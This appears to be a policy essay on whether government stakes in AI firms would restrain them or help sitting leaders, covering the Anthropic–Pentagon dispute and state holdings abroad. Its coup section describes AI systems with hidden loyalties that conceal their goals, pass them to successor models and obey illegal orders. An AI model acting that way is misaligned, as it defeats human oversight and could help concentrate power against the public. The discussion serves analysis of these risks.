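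The fund does try to influence how other investors vote. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025), it publishes its intentions five days before each meeting where practicable and explains its votes against boards, so other investors have time to follow its lead, though too few did at Tesla. Opposition may also lead a chief executive to end the conversations with management that an investor with little voting power depends on. After the fund voted against an earlier pay plan, Musk responded sharply and turned down an invitation to a conference in Oslo, DealStreetAsia reported.

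At the same meeting, the fund voted against a shareholder proposal that Tesla's board invest in Musk's xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn’t Approve of Investment in Musk’s xAI* (2025) reported 1.06 billion votes in favour and 916 million against. The proposal failed only because Tesla treats abstentions as votes against, and there were 473 million of them. The vote was advisory, so the board remained free to invest.

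This is only a partial test of the case for restraint. Norway is a foreign government that was acting as a financial investor, and its stake was about a fifth the size of the one OpenAI has offered Washington. The American government could combine a no vote with its powers as regulator and customer. But Norway's argument ought to have appealed to other shareholders, since the award would dilute their holdings. A state shareholder that wanted to delay a profitable but dangerous AI model would be asking them to give up money, so it should probably expect less support than Norway got.

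### What a director could learn and stop

A public stake would restrain an AI firm mainly through the board. At Alphabet, any director can attend committee meetings, and the board and its committees can hire outside advisers at the company's expense without management's consent. A director chosen by the public could therefore attend meetings of the Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet set up in October 2025, and press it to hire independent experts to examine a new model.

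At an AI developer, such a director might learn that executives were planning a much larger training run or wanted to shorten safety tests to meet a launch date. The director could learn this months before outsiders had a finished model to examine. The government's voluntary review covers only the 30 days before release, when the company has already spent the money and has strong reasons to go ahead.

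Congress could give a regulator the same information by requiring developers to report their training plans, or by placing inspectors inside the companies with a right to attend meetings. The director's main advantage is flexibility. A regulator can usually demand only what the law covers, whereas a director can ask about a danger no legislator has thought of, and can keep asking until the answer makes sense. Because AI changes so quickly, that flexibility could matter a great deal.

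But managers still decide much of what reaches the board, and a director who is unaware of a problem may not know what to ask. Directors also have to keep the company's secrets, so one who discovered a serious danger could argue against a launch in the boardroom but could not ordinarily take the evidence to a regulator or a newspaper. For the public to benefit from what its directors learn, the law would have to specify what they may disclose and to whom.

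A single public director could not block a board decision alone. Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten directors in 2026, so one public director there would have one vote in ten. If the public held half the seats, its directors could block any decision that needed the board's approval, because a tied vote fails. Depending on the company's rules, these decisions could include the budget for a training run, a large contract for computing power or the launch of a model. The public directors could not block decisions that executives can make on their own authority, and they could not dismiss the chief executive without support from the other directors.

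A state with half the shareholder votes in Alphabet could likewise block any candidate for the board, but it might need support from others to elect one of its own. This is because Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require each director to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. By blocking candidates repeatedly, the state could still push the existing directors to negotiate, since none of them could win re-election without its consent.

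A regulator with the right law behind it can order every company to stop and fine those that refuse, while a public director can stop only one company, and only with enough allies on its board. The director is most useful earlier, when a plan is still easy to change and a well-informed objection may be enough to change it. One seat might be sufficient for that, and a government could negotiate for one while owning far less than half the company.

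## How could a public stake hand AI to the leaders already in office?

A state with a majority of the votes in an AI firm can replace the firm's leaders, perhaps with people who will do what the president or prime minister wants. In most industries, the damage would be limited to bad investments and well-paid jobs for a minister's friends. With AI, critics fear that sitting politicians could use the firm's systems to stay in power after voters or courts had ordered them to leave.

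### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Such AI was well beyond what existed when they published in April 2025. They think the danger exists even if AI always does as its makers intend, because its makers may intend it to obey very few people.

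One way to seize power would be to replace people with AI systems loyal to a single leader. In a Forethought scenario, an army buys AI-controlled robots as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The developers, in a hurry, train the robots to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. In a civilian version, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and allows only minimal checks on whether their instructions are legal.

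A developer could also hide the loyalty. The model would appear to serve the public but would work for one person when it got the chance. If AI systems did most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell them to build the same loyalty into the next generation without any other human knowing. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until one was running military equipment. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them.

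Even without a disloyal army, a leader might gain a great deal from exclusive access to the best AI. Millions of copies could write propaganda, look for weaknesses in the constitution, design weapons or break into military computers. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Unequal access already exists in a mild form. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not available to the public, to find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

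Coups are difficult today largely because they need many people to cooperate. Somebody has to drive the tanks, run the tax office and keep the electricity on, and any of them can refuse, delay or warn a journalist. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officers, each of whom independently has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If 50 copies of one AI model with the same 95% chance of obeying replace the officers, the copies will tend to make the same choice, so the chance that all of them obey is close to 95%.

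Real officers watch one another, and many will join whichever side seems to be winning, so their decisions are not independent. But a plotter can't know in advance which side that will be, which probably discourages many attempts. AI would also weaken resistance afterwards, because a strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' work.

Using identical copies can also protect a country. If developers train the model to refuse illegal orders, and the training works, all 50 copies will refuse, and nobody can win a few of them over with threats or promotions. The rules a company trains into its models therefore matter a great deal, and shareholders help choose the people who write them.

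### From votes to the model's rules

Suppose a president wants to use an AI firm's model to help watch political opponents, but the firm's rules forbid it. The state holds slightly more than half the votes. The president first needs the agency that holds the state's shares to obey. In the Intel deal, that agency is the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The agency then replaces the firm's directors. Delaware's default rules let holders of a majority of the votes remove directors without giving a reason or waiting for a meeting. Many listed companies have opted out of some of these rules, and where directors serve overlapping terms, replacing most of them could take two annual meetings.

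The new directors dismiss the chief executive and appoint someone who will change the rule on surveillance. On a ten-member board like Alphabet's, six directors are enough to do this. The president has so far needed eight willing people: the six directors, the commerce secretary and the new chief executive. Each step so far has looked like ordinary company business.

The new chief executive could also delay the public release of the company's strongest model and meanwhile give the president's staff a version with fewer safeguards. This might not look suspicious, because Anthropic has already supplied separate models to national security customers under looser rules than those for the public.

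A government with large stakes in several AI companies could try to merge them. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when a single project is developing the most advanced AI. A merger normally needs the approval of both boards and both sets of shareholders, so a state with just over half the votes in each company could approve it on both sides. The competition agencies that might object are part of the same government. The Sanders bill would forbid the state from using its votes to coordinate competitors, which should rule out such a merger, but a negotiated deal for a public stake might not include that ban.

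All of this assumes that the government holds a majority of the votes or close to it. A government with 5% could not start the process alone. The US government's Intel shares are even less useful, because it must generally vote them as Intel's board recommends. Special terms can give a small stake more influence. In China, for example, the state has obtained board seats at internet companies with stakes of about 1%. A president could also work through a founder who controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's whole board, so a president who swayed him with favours or threats would hardly need the state's own votes.

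Shares would not help with other parts of a coup. Shareholders cannot vote to put an AI system into the army, because officials have to choose and test it, Congress has to fund it, and commanders have to use it. Someone with access to a model's training would have to insert any hidden loyalty and keep it from colleagues, though a chief executive chosen for obedience would be well placed to try. A majority of the votes also would not make judges or state governors accept an illegal order.

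The new chief executive would also still need engineers. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and the employees of a captured company might do the same. But this protection will weaken as AI takes over the engineers' work. Forethought expects systems that can do AI research to lead soon to many of the other dangerous abilities.

### What a government can do without shares

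The table compares a controlling stake with the main powers the American government already has over AI companies.

| Power | What it can obtain | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | Use of a model on agreed terms | The company can refuse the terms |
| Security classification | Secrecy, and a say over who may know about sensitive work | Mostly covers work connected with the government |
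| Export controls | Limits on foreign access to chips and other technology | Cannot make a company build anything |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, and information about the company's work | Congress must renew it; its reach over a model's training is uncertain |
| Controlling stake | The choice of directors and, through them, the chief executive | Duties to other shareholders; staff may leave |

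Classification could help a plotter hide a dangerous project from a company's board as well as from the public, because directors without a security clearance may not learn what the company's secret work for the government involves.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the most forceful of these powers. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to demand safety-test results. The Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, but it is less clear that it could force a company to retrain a model and remove restrictions the company considers essential.

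With these powers, a government can buy, forbid, hide or hurry things, but only the controlling stake lets it appoint the person who decides how the company's future models will behave.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government put extraordinary pressure on Anthropic, an AI company in which it owned no shares. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's rules for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or shut down a model it had delivered. The Pentagon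 seemed content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

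On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

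Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not cooperate during a six-month handover. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours OpenAI had announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. (That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.)

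The law Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on March 4. That morning, the official who had written the justification for it emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

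Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. Lin noted that the government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and objected only that it could not trust Anthropic. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

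In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why an aircraft manufacturer should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

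The government was divided about what to do next. In early September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was standing by its ban on Anthropic despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

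Those two judges ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, over the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. They wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

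On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

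Anthropic has so far lost a large customer because of the pressure, but it has kept both restrictions. Still, one company's refusal may achieve little. The Pentagon had a new supplier by the end of the day, and a leader who wanted to misuse AI would need only one capable company to cooperate.

### Does the government need to own anything?

Some analysts expect the United States to gain control of AI companies through "soft nationalisation", in which the companies stay in private hands while the government's authority over them grows. The Cairo Review describes three stages. Officials first require information, such as reports on large training runs. They then gain a say over risky releases and who may use the models. Finally, they bring the companies into secret development work, with priority access to chips and electricity. A formal takeover would become a serious option only if these steps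 failed or a crisis occurred, because it would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution.

The process has already begun. The June 2026 executive order made early government access to new models voluntary, but the Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect companies to grant it. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to artificial superintelligence. If this continues, sitting leaders could gain early, and perhaps exclusive, access to the strongest AI without the government buying any shares.

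This is a strong argument about access, but the Anthropic dispute shows that changing how a model behaves is harder to do from outside. If the government had been able to choose most of Anthropic's directors, it would not have needed an ultimatum. New directors could have appointed a new chief executive, who might have dropped the two restrictions in a routine update to the company's usage policy. A listed company must quickly disclose a change of directors, but it does not have to disclose what those directors tell the chief executive or every change in how it trains a model.

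Such a change would also be harder to challenge in court. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words, including the social media posts and a four-page memorandum that complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press. A shareholder normally gives no reasons for its vote, so a judge would have much less to examine. There might not even be a lawsuit, because a company whose new board has accepted the government's wishes has no reason to sue, and the people under surveillance may never find out about it.

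Other shareholders could sue if the change harmed the company, but they might well profit from a large military contract, and the Sanders bill would protect many of the state's decisions from such suits. There might also be grounds for a constitutional challenge. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because the government had created it and kept permanent power to appoint most of its board. The First Amendment might also bind an AI company with a majority of state-appointed directors, though the argument is weaker for a private company that the state bought into later.

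Ownership can also last longer than other forms of pressure, because shares don't expire, while contracts end and a new president can withdraw a designation. But the voting rights belong to the government, so a leader who loses an election and leaves office passes them to the winner. A public stake is therefore most dangerous if a leader can use it to avoid leaving.

### A plot inside the company

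Keeping the state out would still leave a danger from the companies' own leaders. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of creating hidden loyalties, above government officials and foreign spies. If a founder held a majority of the votes and the workforce were mostly obedient AI systems, there might be nobody left inside the company who could object.

A public director who pressed for outside audits could make such a plot harder to hide, especially if the auditors also examined the training data and code, as Forethought recommends. Such a director might also have helped in the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon told the California court it feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral views, which is close to a fear of hidden loyalty. A government with a board seat could have asked for an audit before blacklisting the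 company.

But experts need access to a model to find a hidden loyalty, and a government can get that access without voting shares, through inspections required by law or as a customer. When the Pentagon was still using Claude, it tested each new model before approving it, although Forethought warns that even careful tests may miss a well-hidden loyalty. If inspectors found evidence of a planned coup, the government could have the chief executive arrested, whoever held the shares.

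The government's shareholder votes would be most useful when the evidence against a chief executive was worrying but too weak for a prosecution, because shareholders can replace a chief executive without proving a crime. This would be especially valuable at a founder-controlled company, where nobody else could do it. But sitting leaders could use the same power to remove a chief executive just for refusing them. They would also be closer to seizing power than a rebellious founder, because a president already commands the army, while a founder has to get a disloyal model past the army's tests or break into its computers.

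The danger from company leaders therefore justifies inspections, and perhaps a public director, more clearly than it justifies a controlling stake. If the inspectors report only to the president, they may uncover a founder's plot, but they could do little about one that the president had joined. Reporting to members of both parties in Congress as well would make such a plot harder to conceal.

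## What has happened where the state already holds stakes in AI and technology firms?

The US government has no votes in a leading AI developer, so nobody can yet observe how an American president would use them. Governments in China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Turkey already own parts of AI or technology firms. In the last three, a president, a crown prince or a national security adviser chairs the state shareholder.

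| Country | State shareholder | Who directs it | Holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | A fund run by the internet regulator, with other state bodies | The Cyberspace Administration of China | About 1% of subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and others |
| UAE | MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, national security adviser | Stakes of unannounced size in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
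| Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, also prime minister | Humain, an AI company the fund created |
| Turkey | Türkiye Wealth Fund | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | 26.2% of Turkcell, the largest mobile operator |

### China's 1% stakes

China's version of a golden share is the "special management share". In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups buying such shares to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). Over the next few years, state bodies took 1% stakes in the social network Weibo, the video app Kuaishou and the news platforms 36kr and Qutoutiao, Egypt Independent reports.

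Even a 1% stake can matter because the state often buys into a subsidiary that holds operating licences. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, so companies that sell shares abroad tend to put their licences in a separate firm owned by Chinese citizens and control that firm by contract. Weibo's listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, shows that four employees own 99% of the firm holding the licences Weibo needs to run its business in China, and a small investment company owns the other 1%.

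The best-documented purchase is at ByteDance, which created TikTok. In April 2021, ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary sold a 1% stake to a firm owned by three state entities, Euronews (2021) reported. The buyer could name one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Wu was a Communist Party official who had overseen online comments at the internet regulator. Mezha, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Wu has a say in strategy, investment, mergers, profit distribution and the content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. The deal gave the state no shares in TikTok, and ByteDance told Fortune (2023) that the subsidiary had never been TikTok's parent company.

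Wu cannot outvote the other two directors, so his influence must have another source, possibly a veto. The law professor Angela Zhang says in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in ByteDance and Weibo's parent, Sina, let the government veto important corporate decisions and intervene more directly in content. The other directors also know that, whether or not they agree with Wu, the regulator behind the investment can punish the company.

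The Alibaba purchase followed the same pattern. In January 2023 the regulator's fund bought 1% of a subsidiary, which appointed a director named Zhou Mo, the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser, as The Irish Times reported. Tencent, which was discussing a similar sale, reportedly wanted to sell to a state agency from its home city of Shenzhen instead of the Beijing fund. This suggests that Tencent expected the choice of state shareholder to matter.

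Company records confirm the purchases and the new directors. The evidence for the directors' powers over content comes mostly from unnamed people and outside experts, and The Irish Times cautioned that the government's rights were unclear in many of the deals. An analyst quoted by Egypt Independent describes the stakes as a way to censor and spy on users from inside the companies. The analyst may be right, but the reports do not identify any video or post that a state director ordered a company to remove.

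If the accounts are broadly right, tiny public stakes helped Chinese officials restrain some of the world's largest technology firms. Those officials already controlled what people could publish, so the stakes also strengthened China's leaders. Sayari (2026), which sells corporate-records data, thinks President Xi Jinping probably wanted the party and the technology industry to depend on each other more than he wanted to weaken private firms.

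ByteDance and Alibaba have since become major AI developers. The reported powers concern video and news, and it is unclear whether they extend to how the companies train their models. A right to review content could easily cover a chatbot's answers, but the regulator hardly needs shares for that, since China already requires public chatbots to go through a security review. City governments have also invested directly in AI developers, including Zhipu, which received money from funds in Hangzhou and Zhuhai in 2025. Those were ordinary funding rounds, and it is also unclear whether they gave officials any say over the models.

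### Abu Dhabi's money in American labs

Sheikh Tahnoon, a brother of the UAE's president, is the country's national security adviser and deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate. He chairs G42, an AI conglomerate that builds data centres and develops models. In 2024 G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, launched MGX, which he also chairs. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

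MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to the state news agency text in Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). In February it co-led a funding round at Anthropic, and by June it had joined another, worth $65 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that the fund wants to manage more than $100 billion. It has also invested in data centers. Kruppa and Gardizy's *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* reports that MGX will be the largest shareholder in Aligned Data Centers, an American operator that its owners agreed to sell for $40 billion.

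In its public statements, MGX describes these as investments for growth and returns and mentions no board seats or special votes at the three AI developers. At Anthropic, the founders' special share and the trust's power over the board prevent an ordinary investor from gaining formal control, however much it has invested. There is no documented case of MGX restraining one of these companies or changing a model's rules.

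MGX could still have influence without votes. A developer that has returned to MGX five times may want its money again, which would give the developer's executives a reason to avoid offending Sheikh Tahnoon. MGX's stakes in three competing companies might also give it an unusually good view of the industry. Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities* reports that MGX sees no conflict in these holdings, because it regards OpenAI as strongest with consumers and Anthropic with businesses. All of this influence is inferred, and MGX has some reason not to use it, since a public dispute could shut it out of later deals.

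The concentration is easier to see inside the UAE, where the national security adviser also chairs the country's main AI company and its main AI investor, so he would settle any disagreement among the three.

The clearest restraint on G42 came from abroad. According to TBPN Digest's *Abu Dhabi's 'Spy Sheikh' deploys $1.4T fortune into AI* (2025), a brief news summary, the UAE restructured G42 to comply with American export controls and gave Microsoft a seat on its board, after members of Congress worried that technology might leak to Iran and Russia. A minority director can be part of a check on a company close to the state, but G42 also needed American chips, and the threat of losing them probably restrained it more than one director's vote could.

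### Humain and the crown prince

The Saudi state founded its own AI firm rather than buying into a private one. Mohammed bin Salman announced Humain in May 2025 as a company owned by PIF, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He is crown prince, prime minister and chairman of the fund (PIF, 2025), and MEED's *PIF launches AI investment arm* (2025) reported that he also chairs Humain. The company builds data centres, sells computing power and offers an Arabic language model.

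The same man heads the Saudi government, Humain's owner PIF, and Humain's board. In an American company, a dispute over an AI model could set the government against the owners, or the owners against the board. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether PIF's stake restrains Humain, which never had an independent founder to restrain. Adding another shareholder would not necessarily change this. *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*, published by Middle East AI News, reports a preliminary agreement under which the state oil company Aramco would take a significant minority stake in exchange for its own AI businesses, while PIF would keep the majority.

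The documented uses of Humain are mostly economic. It plans a fund of $10 billion, and possibly more by the time it opens, to invest in AI companies worldwide. "We don't do passive investments," its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). He says the fund will back only companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom.

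Those conditions show how a state can get something from an AI company without winning a shareholder vote. Amin is asking for jobs and customers, which many governments ask of foreign investors. But a developer that ran its models in Saudi data centres would also depend on the kingdom for electricity and permits, and moving to another country could take a long time. No public evidence shows that Humain has used this dependence to influence how a model behaves.

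Outside investors could become a modest check. Humain is planning to sell shares to the public and, according to Fortune, wants to raise another $2.5 billion for data centres. It has borrowed against long-term contracts with large technology companies, and Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* describes a $3 billion partnership with the American investment firm Blackstone. Lenders can demand accounts and refuse new loans, but they cannot remove the chairman, and neither could public shareholders while PIF held most of the votes.

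### How a quarter of Turkcell became control

Turkey's case is the most useful for judging critics' fears, because the state took control of a private company, Turkcell, in a country that still holds contested elections. Turkcell is a telecom operator, not an AI developer, but it carries millions of people's calls and data.

Its main shareholders had fought one another for years. In June 2020 the Türkiye Wealth Fund (2020) announced a deal to end the dispute, under which the Swedish company Telia sold out for $530 million and the fund became the largest shareholder, with 26.2%. A quarter of the votes would normally bring influence but not control. The deal got around this by changing the company's charter:

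1. Turkcell turned 15% of its shares into a new class, Group A, and the fund received all of them.
2. The holder of Group A names five of the nine directors, including the chairman.
3. The board needs at least five votes to make a decision.

If the fund's five directors vote together, they can pass any decision, and the other four can neither pass nor block one. The fund could sell its remaining 11.2% and keep this power. Under the charter's one limit, which Turkcell (2024) explained to American investors, the special rights end automatically if Group A no longer belongs to a single shareholder.

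The other shareholders accepted the arrangement willingly. Türkiye Wealth Fund's *Turkcell joins TWF's portfolio* says the charter changes passed with 93% support. BNN Bloomberg's *Turkcell Jumps as Wealth Fund Takes Control and Billionaire Ups Stake* (2020) reports that the share price rose by the most in almost nine years when the fund announced the deal, because the feud had held back the company's growth and dividends. In this sense, the public stake restrained powerful private owners.

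It also gave the president's fund control over who ran the company. Erdoğan chaired the fund, and his son-in-law, the finance minister Berat Albayrak, was its deputy chairman at the time. Al-Monitor (2020) described the fund as a kind of "parallel budget" for an indebted government. Other shareholders in the fund's companies have less protection than usual. The law that created the fund exempts it from some competition and capital-markets rules, and exempts its companies from a rule that would compensate minority shareholders if a controlling owner pursued harmful policies. The Sanders bill, by protecting directors who follow public goals, would also remove some of the pressure on companies to protect other shareholders' interests.

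In 2022 the fund also bought 55% of Türk Telekom, one of Turkcell's two main rivals in mobile services, adding to its smaller existing stake. Turkcell warned investors in its filing that the fund might sometimes favour Türk Telekom.

The most suggestive events came in September and October 2023, when Turkcell changed chief executives twice. Murat Erkan, who had held the post for four years, left without explanation. His replacement, Bülent Aksu, had earlier left Turkcell's finance department for a deputy's post at the finance ministry, according to Mobile World Live. Aksu left within weeks, also without a stated reason. Digital TV Europe's *Turkcell names Ali Taha Koç as new CEO* (2023) reported that the next chief executive was Koç, a former head of the presidency's digital transformation office.

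The board changed at about the same time. Şenol Kazancı, its chairman since September 2023, had been a chief adviser to the president and then head of the state news agency. Ayşe Nur Bahçekapılı, who joined the same month, is a former deputy leader of the ruling party's group in parliament. Turkcell's *Board of Directors* lists her as a current member of a presidential council on legal policy. The wealth fund's chief executive joined the board in 2024.

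These careers show that people close to the president hold important positions at Turkcell, but not that they take orders from him. Koç is also an engineer who developed dozens of patents at Intel, so he had other qualifications for the job. No public evidence shows that Erdoğan ordered the dismissals, or that Turkcell treated his opponents differently afterwards.

The motive for a more recent purchase is also unclear. On December 3, 2026, the wealth fund became the largest shareholder in Togg, a Turkish maker of electric cars, with 35%. On the same day Turkcell paid €88 million for a further 11%, raising its stake to 34%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Wealth fund becomes Togg’s largest shareholder* (2026). Turkcell and the fund, which controls Turkcell's board, now own 69% of Togg between them. The industry minister welcomed the fund's investment. An outsider cannot tell from the transaction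 alone whether Turkcell bought the shares because the government wanted Togg to have friendly owners, or because it had been a partner in the business for years and liked the price.

### Did the stakes cause any of this?

All four governments were powerful before they bought their stakes. Supporters of a public stake can therefore argue that these holdings are a symptom of concentrated power and did little to create it, since a ruler who already controls the courts and the police can make a telephone company obey without owning it.

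The Turkish evidence supports this objection. A board list on KAP, Turkey's platform for company disclosures, appears to show Turkcell's directors in early 2020, before the wealth fund had agreed to buy any shares. The list includes a ruling-party official, classed as an independent member, and the head of a state bank who also sat on the wealth fund's board. So people close to the government had joined the board without the fund's votes. In China the regulator could already fine companies and remove apps, and the Gulf's ruling families governed their countries long before modern AI existed.

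The stakes may have increased leaders' power even if they were also a symptom of it. Before the deal, friendly directors at Turkcell had to work with whatever owners the company had. Afterwards the fund was guaranteed a majority on the board for as long as it kept its special shares. Chinese officials also went to some trouble to obtain board seats at companies they could already punish, which suggests that they expected a director to learn or prevent things that a regulator could not. Or they may simply have found a board seat easier and quieter than a public crackdown.

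To measure how much it adds, a researcher would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the stake. Nobody can observe the second of these, but a similar company can stand in for it. Turkcell's other main rival, Vodafone's Turkish business, is not part of the wealth fund's portfolio. Suppose a researcher counted the senior posts held by former government officials at both companies, before and after 2020. A rough estimate of the stake's effect would be

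(Turkcell after − Turkcell before) − (Vodafone after − Vodafone before).

If the number of such posts had changed by the same amount at both companies, the estimate would be zero, and the objection would look stronger. The method assumes that the two companies would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful here, because the state chose Turkcell when its owners were fighting, and Vodafone has a foreign parent. China offers more companies to compare, and the state bought its stakes in them at different times, so a researcher could check whether each platform began deleting more political posts soon after its deal, compared with platforms that had not yet sold shares.

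Even a good estimate from these countries might not hold for a democracy like the United States, where the effect could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because independent courts and a free press could stop an American president from using a stake as freely as Erdoğan could. It could be larger because a leader who is already dominant has little left to gain from a few more board seats, while a president whom companies can still refuse might gain a great deal.

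The most useful evidence would come from democracies where the state bought shares for reasons unrelated to a leader's ambitions, as in the bank rescues of 2008. Researchers could follow those companies through a change of government and compare them with similar private ones. Critics of state ownership would have a strong case if each new government replaced the directors and chief executives with its allies and the companies then favoured the party in office. The case for state ownership would be strong if directors usually served out their terms and sometimes refused a minister's request without losing their jobs.

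The research would have to include governments that tried to use their shares for political ends and failed, because successful abuses attract more attention. It would also have to examine what the companies did, such as whose data they handed over or whose messages they promoted, because a director's past job as a minister or banker doesn't reliably show whether they are independent. South Korea and Hungary come closer to this test because voters there have removed governments from office. South Korea's national pension fund became part of a presidential scandal, and Hungary's government moved public assets into foundations.

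Few democracies own shares in AI companies, so much of the evidence would have to come from banks, energy and telecoms. An American version of the ByteDance stake might have added to that evidence, but the White House decided against one. In September 2025 an official said the deal for TikTok's American business would include no golden share and no government-appointed director (Clifford, 2025, *US Won't Get Stake or 'Golden Share' in TikTok Deal*).

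## Does a government go easy on firms it owns?

Democratic governments have long owned power plants, water utilities and phone companies while also regulating them. The two roles conflict because a shareholder gains when the company's value rises, while a regulator sometimes has to do things that lower it, such as delaying a product or imposing a fine. If owning shares in an AI firm made a government reluctant to regulate it, the public stake would protect the firm's leaders instead of restraining them.

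### What a safety rule costs the owner

Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion, and a proposed rule would require six months of outside testing before it releases a new model. Investors expect the delay to reduce profits, so the company's value falls by 10%, or $50 billion. A government with a 5% stake loses $2.5 billion, while one with a 50% stake loses $25 billion.

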